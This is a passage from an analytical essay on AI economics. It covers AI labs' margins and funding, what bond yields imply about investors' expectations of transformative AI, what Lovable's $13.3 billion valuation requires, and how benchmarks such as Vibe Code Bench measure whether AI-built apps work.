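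Slok's operating margin of minus 59% is the average of estimates for just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and his category includes no app builders. Anthropic has since reported an operating margin of about 8% for the quarter he used. If Slok's estimate for Anthropic was close to that, OpenAI's margin must have been about minus 126% to produce his average. His figure therefore reflects a serious problem at OpenAI rather than across the whole industry. In the third quarter, even after its costs jumped, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating expenses.

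The reason a lab loses money also matters. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, so it earned considerably more from customers than it spent serving them. Much of its other spending goes toward future models and growth. Young companies often use investors' money for that. A lab could cut some of this spending if funding became scarce, an option that a company losing money on every customer doesn't have.

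Slok's objection is stronger when applied to the labs' customers. Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too* uses data from the payments company Ramp to show that venture capital firms back 80% of the top 1% of spenders on AI, compared with 13% of typical spenders. When Harvey's gross margin was minus 50%, investors were covering a third of the cost of serving its customers. Some of Anthropic's revenue must come from startups in a similar position. However, a venture-backed startup doesn't necessarily lose money on its customers, and the Ramp figures don't show how much of the labs' revenue comes from startups that do.

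Chip companies have also begun to fund their own customers. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were among the investors who agreed in advance to buy shares in the IPO. Anthropic can spend that money on computing, which would return part of it to the companies that invested.

Nvidia does have many customers with large incomes of their own. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-center products in the quarter it reported in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their profits from advertising and cloud computing can pay for many of those chips, so the spending could continue for some time even if investors lost interest in the labs. But money from search advertisements doesn't show that people will pay for AI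 either. Slok seems to underestimate how much customers contribute, at least at Anthropic, but he seems right that chip sales now exceed what users pay for AI.

### What this view still has to assume

Demand has to last as well as grow. A company that tries AI for a year because its competitors do adds to revenue now but may not renew. The sum that customers must eventually pay is also still rising. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending at $892 billion for 2026 and $1.13 trillion for 2027. In September 2025, analysts had expected about half as much for each year. Revenue from present capability might cover the data centers that companies were planning then but not the ones they are planning now.

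Costs also have to stay tolerable. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. Together these equal more than 15 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments will be spread over many years, and long-term contracts should lower the cost of each unit of computing. But Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than the company can get out of its contracts. If growth slowed sharply, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing it had ordered in expectation of more customers.

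Price competition may be the biggest danger. PitchBook calculated that if Anthropic's gross margin were below 35%, its fair value would fall by 70% to 81%. At a 44% margin, Anthropic spends 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. If costs and use stayed the same, a 14% price cut would bring the margin down to 35%. Lower prices could attract enough extra use to keep revenue growing, but they would reduce what Anthropic earns from each unit it sells.

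So far the price cuts have been manageable. Price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that competition could leave OpenAI and Anthropic "kind of like Uber and Lyft", making money but less profitable than Google or Apple. That outcome is more likely if models stop improving, because rivals would then catch up. Even if customers got great value from AI at its present level and paid hundreds of billions of dollars a year for it, the labs' shareholders could still lose most of their money.

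## What market prices say about investors' expectations

Even if AI valuations depend on a leap in capability, investors may not expect one. They might be counting on something smaller, or might not have thought it through. Government bonds offer one way to check, because their prices should change if investors expect AI to transform the whole economy soon.

Basil Halperin, the economist who compared the labs to Uber and Lyft, helped develop this test. In a January 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), counts AI as transformative if it makes the world economy grow by at least 30% a year or drives humanity extinct. AI could match a well-educated adult, and so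 count as AGI, without doing either.

### The interest-rate test

Someone who expects to be rich in ten years has little reason to save now. If most people expect that, they save less and want to borrow more, so interest rates rise. Expecting extinction also raises rates, because people have little reason to save money they won't live to spend, so the test works for either expectation.

The blog post summarizes the argument in a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

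r = ρ + σg

- r is the real interest rate over a given period.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer having something now to having it later. It includes the chance that they won't live to enjoy it.
- σ (sigma) is how strongly people want to keep their spending even over time.
- g is the growth in consumption that people expect.

The academic paper writes the last term as g/σ, because there σ stands for the reciprocal, people's willingness to shift spending between years.

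With the paper's baseline values of 1% for ρ and 1 for σ, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3% (1% + 2%). The rate would rise to 6% if people came to expect 5% growth, and to 31% if they expected 30%. The size of the effect depends on σ, which economists can't measure precisely. If σ is 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the rate from 5% to 11%.

Actual rates have been far below 31%. According to Chow and colleagues, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.75% in March, when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal historical range. So investors aren't confident that explosive growth or extinction is coming in the next few decades.

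Investors could still think it's possible, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that by the time a 30-year bond pays out, its owner will be dead, or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond should then be worth about 10% less, which raises its yield (the annual return to someone who buys it today) by only about 0.35 percentage points. In the earlier example of a lab that would be worth $5 trillion with AGI, a 10% chance of AGI accounted for about 65% of the lab's price. Investors could therefore be buying AI shares for a small chance of a very large gain without having much effect on bond yields.

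Rates might also stay low even if investors expected a transformation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept that people may keep saving if growth brings new goods they badly want. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy an extra decade of healthy life in 2045 has a good reason to save now.

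Another objection is that investors who expect AI to transform the world soon have little reason to bet on it, because they may be dead or very rich by the time the bet pays off. But they could profit sooner if other investors came to agree with them and interest rates rose.

### Why share prices are a poor signal

It might seem simpler to look at the share prices of AI companies. A basic formula shows why those are hard to interpret:

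price = dividend / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors demand from the share (the real interest rate plus a reward for risk), and g is the growth rate of the company's dividends, not of the whole economy. If r is 7% and g is 3%, a share paying a $1 dividend is worth $1 / 0.04, or $25.

If AI raises the economy's growth from 2% to 5%, and interest rates rise by three percentage points as in the bond example, r goes from 7% to 10%. If the company's dividends now grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $1 / 0.05, or $20. The company is growing faster, but its share price has fallen from 25 to 20 times its dividend. Dividend growth would have to reach 6% just to keep the price at $25. Chow and colleagues conclude that even an AI boom with no risk of extinction could raise or lower share prices, depending on σ.

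Share prices also depend on which companies win. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that OpenAI's new model Astra was AGI. Roytburg reported that on the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while CoreWeave's rose 15%. One analyst attributed this to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead, which helped the companies that depend on it most. If that's right, the prices could have moved without investors changing their minds about AGI.

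### What happened to bonds when labs released new models

If investors learn about AI's future from new models, bond yields should move when the labs release them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

They tracked yields on ordinary US Treasury bonds and on TIPS, government bonds that protect their owners from inflation. Their main window ran from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it, partly because outsiders sometimes get a model early. To see whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year.

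After the releases, yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the interest-rate test, yields should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was coming.

The statistical evidence for the fall is moderate. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, results this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, and about 13% in the longer one.

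Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad by checking whether the median predicted date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, while the changes around the other 13 were smaller and statistically insignificant. The S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern around either group.

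Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They define it more broadly than Chow and colleagues do, as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on the risk of human extinction. In a simple model of the economy, the average release would mean that investors had lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, a very large change. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprising and consider other explanations.

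Halperin told Roytburg that the falling yields suggest "the market on average has been disappointed". Disappointment is hard to reconcile with yields falling most around the releases that made forecasters more optimistic, though bond investors might have expected even more than the forecasters did.

Another explanation is that AI could make many savers poorer even as it makes the economy richer. Workers who expect to lose income would save more, which would push interest rates down. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting transformative AI would raise rates substantially, in a model where a household's wealth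 when the AI arrives determines how much of the AI's labor it controls. The two models make different assumptions and reach opposite results, so the direction of the effect is less certain than the Ramsey rule suggests.

Good news about AI might also make US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth greatly increases tax revenue but adds little to government spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower over a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, so investors might accept lower yields. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against this explanation.

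Unrelated news is more likely to have moved the bonds over a long window. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used three-day windows around 26 releases instead. Four estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points during those windows, although they had risen by about one point or more since their lows in 2020 and 2021. Both studies found that rates fell around releases, so news about new models doesn't seem to explain why real rates have risen this decade. Neither study can show why investors reacted as they did.

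### A large boom, but no singularity

In September 2026, Halperin told Roytburg that, as a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real interest rates. If investors believed AI executives who talk about growth of 10% or more, real rates would be near 10%. Halperin expects the next five years to bring "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard", rather than the singularity, an explosive acceleration in technological progress. Roytburg concluded that market prices seem consistent with that forecast.

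The evidence that investors don't expect a singularity is much stronger than the evidence that they expect a boom. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, but from very low levels during the pandemic. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the rise probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation, so it may not reflect the three or four points of extra growth that his rule would imply. He also said that even 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. He later attributed part of the rise to spending on data centers, which raises rates because companies borrow to pay for it, whether or not the AI turns out to be transformative.

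Other forces can also hide AI's effect on interest rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reported that weaker housing investment was offsetting the upward pressure from data centers. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compared the present with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7%. He argues that real rates are lower now than they would be if a similarly lasting boom were coming. If he is right, bond investors may not expect even the boom that Halperin forecasts.

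Continued progress could support some boom in AI without AGI or systems that work reliably unsupervised. Bond prices are good evidence that investors in general aren't confident of AGI that transforms the economy, but weak evidence about whether buyers of AI shares are paying for a small chance of it.

### Why this can't settle the price of an app builder

Interest rates reflect expectations about the whole economy, and app builders are a tiny part of it. Suppose app builders became reliable enough to use without an expert and earned an extra $30 billion a year as a result, more than twice Lovable's valuation. That would be about 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. Spread over five years, it would add about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth and, by Halperin's rule, about the same to interest rates. That is too small to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements,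 so Treasury yields would look the same even if Lovable's investors were counting entirely on this improvement.

A private company's valuation is more directly relevant, but far fewer people influence it. In public markets, an investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. In a private funding round, such investors usually stay out.

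For example, suppose ten investors consider buying shares in Acorn, the invented app builder. Nine think the company is worth $30 million, and one thinks it is worth $60 million and has $3 million to invest. Acorn sells to the tenth investor and announces a $60 million valuation, although the average estimate was $33 million. If Acorn's shares traded publicly, the other nine could sell them short and push the price down. They might not push it all the way to $33 million, because short selling is expensive and losses can be very large if the price rises.

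Private investors often see accounts that the public can't, so the tenth investor might be better informed than an outside sceptic. But we can't tell from the $60 million price whether that investor is paying for better AI or just for more customers.

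## What Lovable's valuation requires

The investors who bought Lovable shares in August 2026, at a $13.3 billion valuation, will make money only if someone later pays more for those shares. We can estimate the revenue this would require, and then consider whether Lovable could earn that much before its product is reliable enough to use without an expert.

### Whether growth is slowing

Lovable's valuation doubled in eight months. In December 2025 the company raised $330 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion, according to Cooley's *Lovable Raises $330 Million Series B* (2025), a notice from its law firm. ARR grew even faster:

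| Date | ARR that Lovable gave |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | $100 million |
| November 2025 | $200 million |
| January 2026 | $300 million |
| February 2026 | $400 million |
| June 2026 | over $500 million |
| August 2026 | nearly $600 million |
| September 23, 2026 | $600 million |
| November 19, 2026 | "over $600 million" |

The first four figures come from the business site Founded, and the June figure from TechCrunch's *Lovable says it has hit $500M in annualized revenue* (2026). In August, Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026) reported that the company was "tracking toward" $600 million by the end of the month. *Lovable says two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use it* (Constantin, 2026) reported the September figure, which co-founder Fabian Hedin gave at a conference. The last figure comes from *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026),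 a post by Lovable's head of growth. No auditor has checked these numbers.

Growth has slowed since the winter. ARR rose by $100 million in one month early in the year, and the next $100 million took around three months. *Lovable raises $400 million Series C at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026), a blog post, put the annualized growth rate between March and August at about 110% to 120%. That figure seems to leave out compounding. A company that grows by 50% in five and a half months would, at that pace, grow by about 140% in a year.

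It's harder to tell what has happened since August. Verna's figure is the same as Hedin's from two months earlier, apart from the word "over". Growth may have nearly stopped, or Lovable may simply report round numbers. If ARR was $600 million at the end of August and kept growing at 140% a year, it would have reached about $730 million by November 19, and Verna would presumably have written "over $700 million". So growth has probably slowed again. If ARR was still below $700 million, its annual growth rate since August was less than about 100%, but could have been almost anything below that.

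Usage figures are inconclusive. Monthly visits to apps built with Lovable rose from 720 million in June to more than 900 million in August and more than 1 billion in November. People started a million new projects a week in June and 1.2 million a week in November. But in March, Lovable's chief revenue officer, Ryan Meadows, put the number at 200,000 a day, according to Briefly's *AI vibe coding darling Lovable is racing toward $1 billion in revenue*. That is 1.4 million a week, so either people start fewer projects now than they did in the spring, or Lovable has changed how it counts them.

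Lovable has also fallen short of its executives' hopes. In August 2025, chief executive Anton Osika hoped to reach $1 billion of ARR within twelve months (Davis, 2025, *Loveable projects $1B in ARR within next 12 months*), but the company reached about $600 million. Meadows said in March that ARR could pass $1 billion by the end of 2026. If ARR was below $700 million on November 19, Lovable would have had to add more than $300 million in six weeks. The August 2026 investors could see that Lovable had fallen short of Osika's hope, but they still invested at twice the December valuation.

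### Working backwards from the price

Lovable's August valuation of $13.3 billion is about 22 times its ARR of $600 million. In December, the multiple was 33 on the latest ARR Lovable had announced. Sacra's *Lovable*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, estimates ARR of $250 million at the end of 2025, which would put the December multiple at 26. On either figure, investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in August than in December. That is some evidence that the valuation rose because Lovable was selling more, rather than because investors had become more excited about future AI.

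Suppose an investor who bought in August wants a return of 25% a year for five years. Venture investors need high returns from their successes because many of their other investments fail. Lovable would have to be worth

$13.3 billion × 1.25⁵ = $40.6 billion

in August 2031. By then it would be a bigger company that was growing more slowly, so buyers would probably pay a lower multiple. At 8 times revenue, a $40.6 billion company needs about $5.1 billion of revenue. To get there from $600 million in five years, revenue has to grow by 53% a year.

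The answer changes a lot with the return and the multiple:

| Yearly return | Value needed in 2031 | Revenue and yearly growth needed at a multiple of 8 | Revenue and yearly growth needed at a multiple of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $40.6 billion | $5.1 billion, 53% | $8.1 billion, 68% |
| 15% | $26.8 billion | $3.3 billion, 41% | $5.4 billion, 55% |
| 0% | $13.3 billion | $1.7 billion, 23% | $2.7 billion, 35% |

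Both multiples are assumptions. The lower one might suit Lovable better, because paying for AI models reduces its gross margin. *When the music stops* (Johnsson, 2026), a commentary by the co-founder of the investment firm Oxx, puts the gross margins of traditional software companies at 70% to 80%. Sacra puts Lovable's at 36% in May 2025, with a target of 65% for the second half of 2026. On $5.1 billion of revenue, a 75% margin would leave $3.8 billion for other costs and profit, while a 36% margin would leave $1.8 billion.

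The table also leaves out dilution. When a company issues new shares to raise money or pay its staff, each existing investor owns a smaller part of it. If new shares cut the August investors' portion by a fifth, Lovable would have to be worth about $51 billion to give them their 25%. At a multiple of 8, that requires growth of 60% a year.

Lovable would also reach $5.2 billion if its growth slowed each year, with revenue doubling in the first year and then growing by 70%, 50%, 35% and 25%. Fast-growing companies often slow down in roughly this way, so 53% a year looks much less demanding at the start than at the end. If ARR had grown at 53% a year since August, it would have been about $660 million on November 19, which is consistent with Verna's "over $600 million".

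The bottom row shows the growth Lovable needs for its investors to break even, which is 23% a year at a multiple of 8. So Lovable could grow far more slowly than it has so far without losing most of its value, unless the multiple also fell sharply.

### How big a company that would be

Lovable's cheapest paid plan, Pro, costs $25 a month, and its Business plan costs $50, according to Lovable's *Pricing*. Each price covers a workspace that any number of people can share. To earn $5.1 billion a year, Lovable would need about 17 million workspaces at $25 or 8.5 million at $50.

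Many customers spend more than the minimum. In July 2025, when ARR was $100 million, Lovable had 180,000 paying subscribers, according to Analytics India Magazine. A month later, GuruFocus' *This Startup Is Adding $15M a Month* put the number at around 250,000. The July figures work out to an average of about $46 a month per subscriber, including any large contracts. At that average, Lovable would have roughly 1.1 million paying customers today and would need about 9 million in 2031.

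A much smaller number of heavy users could bring in the same revenue. HostAdvice's *Lovable Pricing* lists the largest Pro plan at $2,250 a month for 10,000 credits. Fewer than 190,000 customers at that price would be enough. But heavy use raises Lovable's bill for AI models, so this revenue isn't necessarily more profitable.

With $5.1 billion of revenue, Lovable would be about the size of Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work. Atlassian, founded in 2002, reported revenue of about $5.2 billion for the year to June 2025. Lovable would have to reach that size about seven years after launching its product. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024. The venture arms of Atlassian and HubSpot bought Lovable shares in December.

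Johnsson made a similar comparison in a February commentary in Fortune, using the December price. An investor who bought in at $6.6 billion would have to sell at $66 billion to make ten times their money, and fewer than ten public cloud software companies were worth more than $60 billion. From the August price, a tenfold return would require a valuation of $133 billion.

A tenfold return is a demanding test, however. It means 58% a year over five years, though only 26% a year over ten. Johnsson also says there is nothing wrong with Lovable's valuation in itself. He objects that prices like this encourage investors to treat every AI startup as a future giant, when 99% of them aren't. That's a good reason to be careful with the next app builder, but it's weak evidence on whether Lovable is one of the exceptions.

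### Who could supply the revenue

Many people use Lovable casually, to make a simple tool or a prototype, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Lovable’s CEO targets enterprise customers*. Present models are good enough for these hobbyists, but hobbyists have little reason to spend much, and they have other options. Sacra lists ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Muse among the assistants that people use for other things but that can already build small websites or apps. Continued progress would improve those assistants too, and Lovable might lose some hobbyists to them.

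Founders are probably worth more, because a founder whose app succeeds keeps paying after building it, for hosting and for any AI features inside the app. Lovable gives the example of WNTD, a British fashion app that has signed up hundreds of thousands of customers and raised £3 million. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* reports that over half of the respondents to a user survey said they were building a business, though respondents may well be more committed than the average user.

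Founders need their software to work, but they may not need it to work without an expert's help. They can launch with some faults and hire a programmer once money is coming in. The hairdresser could pay a freelancer to check the deposit system, although that might easily cost more than a year's subscription to Lovable. The danger for Lovable is that the programmer then moves the app to another platform.

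Large companies could pay the most. If all $5.1 billion came from the Fortune 500, each company would have to spend an average of about $10 million a year. Lovable says it has reached employees at nearly two-thirds of them, but that could mean one person with a $25 subscription at each company. Hedin said staff often find Lovable by themselves, and their employers later come to Lovable with thousands of apps and ask what to do. Osika told Nolan in November 2025 that some of these customers had gone on to sign multimillion-dollar deals.

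What these companies build matters as much as what they pay, because two of the uses don't require Lovable to be reliable without supervision. *Lovable hits $6.6 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that teams at the software company Zendesk went from idea to working prototype in three hours instead of six weeks. Engineers can rebuild a prototype before customers see it. Other companies use Lovable for internal tools that their engineers had no time to make, where a fault will often just annoy a few colleagues.

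Osika also said some organizations were building core business systems entirely on Lovable. Hedin said Deutsche Telekom had made more than 2,000 applications for "load-bearing" uses. Nursa, an American company with more than 200 employees, is retiring ten software products as its teams build their own.

Unsupervised reliability matters here. If a sales manager builds a system that holds customers' contracts, somebody has to know whether a stranger can read them, and the manager can't tell from the code. A large company can ask its engineers to check. If each of Deutsche Telekom's apps needed two days of checking a year, 2,000 of them would occupy about 18 engineers, which a company of that size can afford. But people often used Lovable because engineers didn't have time, so every day of checking removes part of the benefit.

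Hedin acknowledged that security teams worry about all this new code, "rightfully so", and Lovable's own security record gives them some reason to. Lovable works with customers' technology chiefs to decide who may build what and which data each app can reach. These controls limit the damage a bad app can do, and Lovable can add them without better models, but the sales manager can't use them to check whether the app is correct.

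### What Lovable and its investors say they are building

Lovable wants customers to use its product to run their businesses as well as build them. In August the company said the product would spot what needs attention and do more of the work without waiting for a prompt. In *Fabian Hedin (Lovable)* (2026), Hedin told the French business site JDN that the goal was to become the "co-founder" of a customer's startup. Osika has talked of making "the last piece of software" that companies need.

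An agent that acts without being asked has to be right more often than one that waits for approval, so this part of the plan depends on better AI, and perhaps on AI that is reliable without supervision. Much of the rest is ordinary software work. Lovable is connecting its product to Microsoft's and Salesforce's, and plans to grow to about 450 staff this year. It had 146 in June (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*).

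The investors' public case is mostly about the number of possible customers. Menlo Ventures' *Software Creation for All* (2025) says that about 50 million people can code, while more than a billion other knowledge workers have ideas for software and couldn't build it until now. The 9 million customers in the earlier calculation would be less than 1% of that billion. Menlo, which helped lead both rounds, argues that people can already build software, and doesn't mention AGI or a future breakthrough.

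This is a sales pitch, and the billion people are those who might want software, not those who will pay for it every month. Menlo also owns part of Anthropic, so it can benefit from what Lovable spends on AI as well as from Lovable's shares. The August round's other leader, the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, had a political reason to invest. *It's still day zero* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund exists partly because European startups keep moving away as they grow. A fund with that purpose might accept a return closer to 15% than 25%.

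Lovable could plausibly earn its investors a 15% return without AI that is reliable enough to work unsupervised. At a valuation of 8 times revenue, it would need $3.3 billion a year, or 6 million customers paying the July 2025 average of $46 a month. That is more than five times the 1.1 million customers it would have today at the same average. For a 25% return, it would also need about 900 large companies paying $2 million a year each, which they could spend on prototypes and on tools that their own engineers check. If buyers in 2031 will pay only 5 times revenue, the 25% return would require another $3 billion a year. Lovable would have trouble finding that much unless companies were willing to let people who can't code build and run their important systems.

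## What app builders promise and what controlled tests find

Whether companies should trust app builders with important systems depends on how well the software they produce works when no expert checks it. Several groups of researchers have measured this, but most tested the AI models that app builders use rather than the app builders themselves, and most did not study the app after it was finished.

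### Which promises can be tested

*Shift-Up* (Lipsanen, Kalliokoski and colleagues, 2026) describes the main promises of products such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt as faster delivery and no need for software expertise. It reports that Lovable, for example, promises customers they need no coding proficiency. The researchers visited the three products' websites in February 2026.

"No coding needed" is testable, but it can mean two things. It might mean that the hairdresser can get a booking site without writing code, which is plainly true. It might also promise that the result will be reliable without supervision, a much stronger claim. A company can advertise the weaker claim while its customers understand it as the stronger one.

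Other claims are harder to test. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) cites a page by Base44, another app builder, titled "Build powerful apps and websites fast". "Fast" can be measured once someone decides when an app counts as finished, but "powerful" is too vague to test. The title of Anthropic's case study about Lovable gives a number, "20x faster", but testing it would require knowing whose speed is the baseline. Osika's talk of making "the last piece of software" that companies need is an ambition that no experiment could refute.

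A company that calls its apps "production-ready" is claiming that the features work, the data stays private, and someone can change the app later without breaking it. An app can pass a test of one of these claims and fail tests of the others.

### How Vibe Code Bench works

The most detailed public test of whether the features work is Vibe Code Bench, from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, *Vibe Code Bench*, March 2026). It has 100 specifications for web apps, written in non-technical language. Of these, 24 are for personal apps such as a habit tracker, 45 are for apps a founder might build alone, such as one for reserving parking spaces, and 31 are for internal business tools, such as one for approving purchases. The published scores come from 50 of the specifications.

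An AI model drafted the specifications and tests, and product managers revised them. Vals AI made the specifications longer than the prompts people type into vibe-coding tools, but much shorter than a professional requirements document. It wanted independent developers to be able to build an app that passes every test. The hairdresser's first message would probably leave much more to guesswork.

The model then has up to five hours to build each app. It gets a terminal, a browser, a Supabase back end, a test version of Stripe and a dummy email server. It can't ask questions, and nobody tells it about faults. Every model works in the same harness, a modified version of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, so the scores don't directly measure Lovable or Replit. An app builder with a better harness might score higher with the same model.

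An AI browser agent grades each app by clicking through it as a person would. It follows a set of workflows, each a sequence of user actions that passes or fails. On the hairdresser's site, one workflow might be to create an account, choose a time, pay the deposit and check that the booking appears. The 100 specifications have 964 workflows, made up of 10,131 steps. The 50 specifications used for the published scores have 473 workflows, or about 9.5 per app, with about 11 steps each.

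An app's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is its average over the 50 apps. An app that doesn't start scores zero. In the March version, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded.

Tran and colleagues used an AI to grade the apps, so they compared its judgments with those of human reviewers. Three models each built the same six apps, and two reviewers from a team of three tested each of the 18 apps by hand, with 1,401 steps to judge in total. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chosen grader, agreed with the reviewers 86% of the time on average, while GPT-5.2 agreed with them only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. An AI can therefore grade these apps nearly as consistently as people do, but a poor choice of grader would have made the scores unreliable.

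### From 61.8% to 83.5%

The best model in the March paper, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. By October the top score had reached about 92%. On December 3, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 83.5%.

The score fell after October because the grading changed. On November 23, Vals AI began to require every step of a workflow to succeed, and it applied the new rule to apps that the models had already built. Under the old rule, a workflow with 11 steps could pass with one failure, since 10 out of 11 is 91%. If the hairdresser's booking workflow had only one fault, charging the deposit twice, it would have passed in October but would now rightly fail.

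Part of the October score therefore came from near misses. No model on the December leaderboard scores above 83.5%, so the October leader seems to have lost at least eight points. The near misses were probably worth more than that, because other changes should have raised scores. A second AI judge now reviews each failure against screenshots and other evidence, and discards any that the browser agent caused. Vals AI also fixed or removed test steps that were ambiguous or impossible to complete.

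In the new grading, the second judge reviews only failures, so nothing corrects the browser agent when it passes a broken feature. Vals AI has also replaced the browser agent's model since the human agreement study, so the 86% figure doesn't measure the current grader's accuracy.

Even so, the models have clearly improved a lot. Fable 5.2 fails about 16% of workflows under the strict rule, while the best model in March failed 38% under the lenient one. However, newer models may have learned from material related to the test, because Tran and colleagues published the apps the models built and records of how they built them. The order of the top models is also uncertain. With only 50 apps, the leading score in March had a standard error of 4.7 points, and Fable 5.2 leads the next model by less than three points.

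A separate benchmark shows a similar rise. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks based on 15 apps that Replit's users had made. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct result on 46% of its first tries. *Vibe Check* (Vaezipoor) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 87.8% by May 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes adding features to existing apps, while the second covers only new apps and uses a larger set of 24.

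ViBench comes from people with an interest in the result. Many of them work at Replit, and others work at Georgian, an investment firm that led Replit's $400 million funding round in March 2026 at a $9 billion valuation. But the paper called even the best models "far from reliable", which does not help Replit sell its product. The benchmark's automatic grader also agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps, which makes the early results easier to trust.

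Vals AI's page also mentions a test called Vibe Code Bench 1-100, which uses the same strict rule, but gives no scores for it.

### How many whole apps work

A customer needs the whole app to work, and an app with a score of 83.5% has something wrong with it. If each workflow had an 83.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all 9.5 workflows in an average app would pass is

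0.835⁹·⁵ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. An app with only 6 workflows would have a 34% chance of being perfect, and one with 23 would have less than a 2% chance. For nine out of ten average apps to be perfect, each workflow would have to pass almost 99% of the time.

In practice, failures aren't independent. If the login on the hairdresser's site is broken, every workflow that starts by logging in will fail. Most of the other features are much more likely to work if the login and the database both do.

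In the March results, failures clustered strongly in the same apps. The five best models together built 250 apps and scored about 56% on average. Of those apps, 22 were perfect and 32 scored zero. If failures had been independent, we would expect about one perfect app and probably none that scored zero.

The real share of perfect apps in December is therefore probably higher than 18%. It can't be higher than 83.5%, and it would only be that high if every imperfect app scored zero. Even then, about one app in six wouldn't work properly.

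Tran and colleagues found that better models scored higher mostly because they produced fewer apps that scored zero, not because they got slightly better at everything. That helps customers less than it might seem, because an app that scores zero is the easiest to deal with. The hairdresser can see that nothing works and start again before any client has paid. The next attempt could easily be better, since the same model can build apps of very different quality from the same specification. An app that passes nine workflows out of ten is more dangerous because the hairdresser is likely to publish it.

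Unlike the models in the benchmark, an app builder's agent can get feedback from its customer. If the hairdresser notices the last fault and describes it well, the agent may be able to fix it. The 83.5% measures what a model builds alone, so an attentive customer could end up with a better app.

### Which apps are hardest to build

Scores in the March paper varied a lot with the kind of app:

| Kind of app (number tested) | GPT-5.3-Codex | Average of 16 models |
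|---|---|---|
| Personal apps (12) | 76.9% | 43.0% |
| Apps for a solo founder (22) | 62.5% | 29.9% |
| Internal business tools (16) | 49.4% | 18.6% |
| Any app without email or payments (37) | 71.3% | 34.2% |
| Any app with both (7) | 29.6% | 13.5% |

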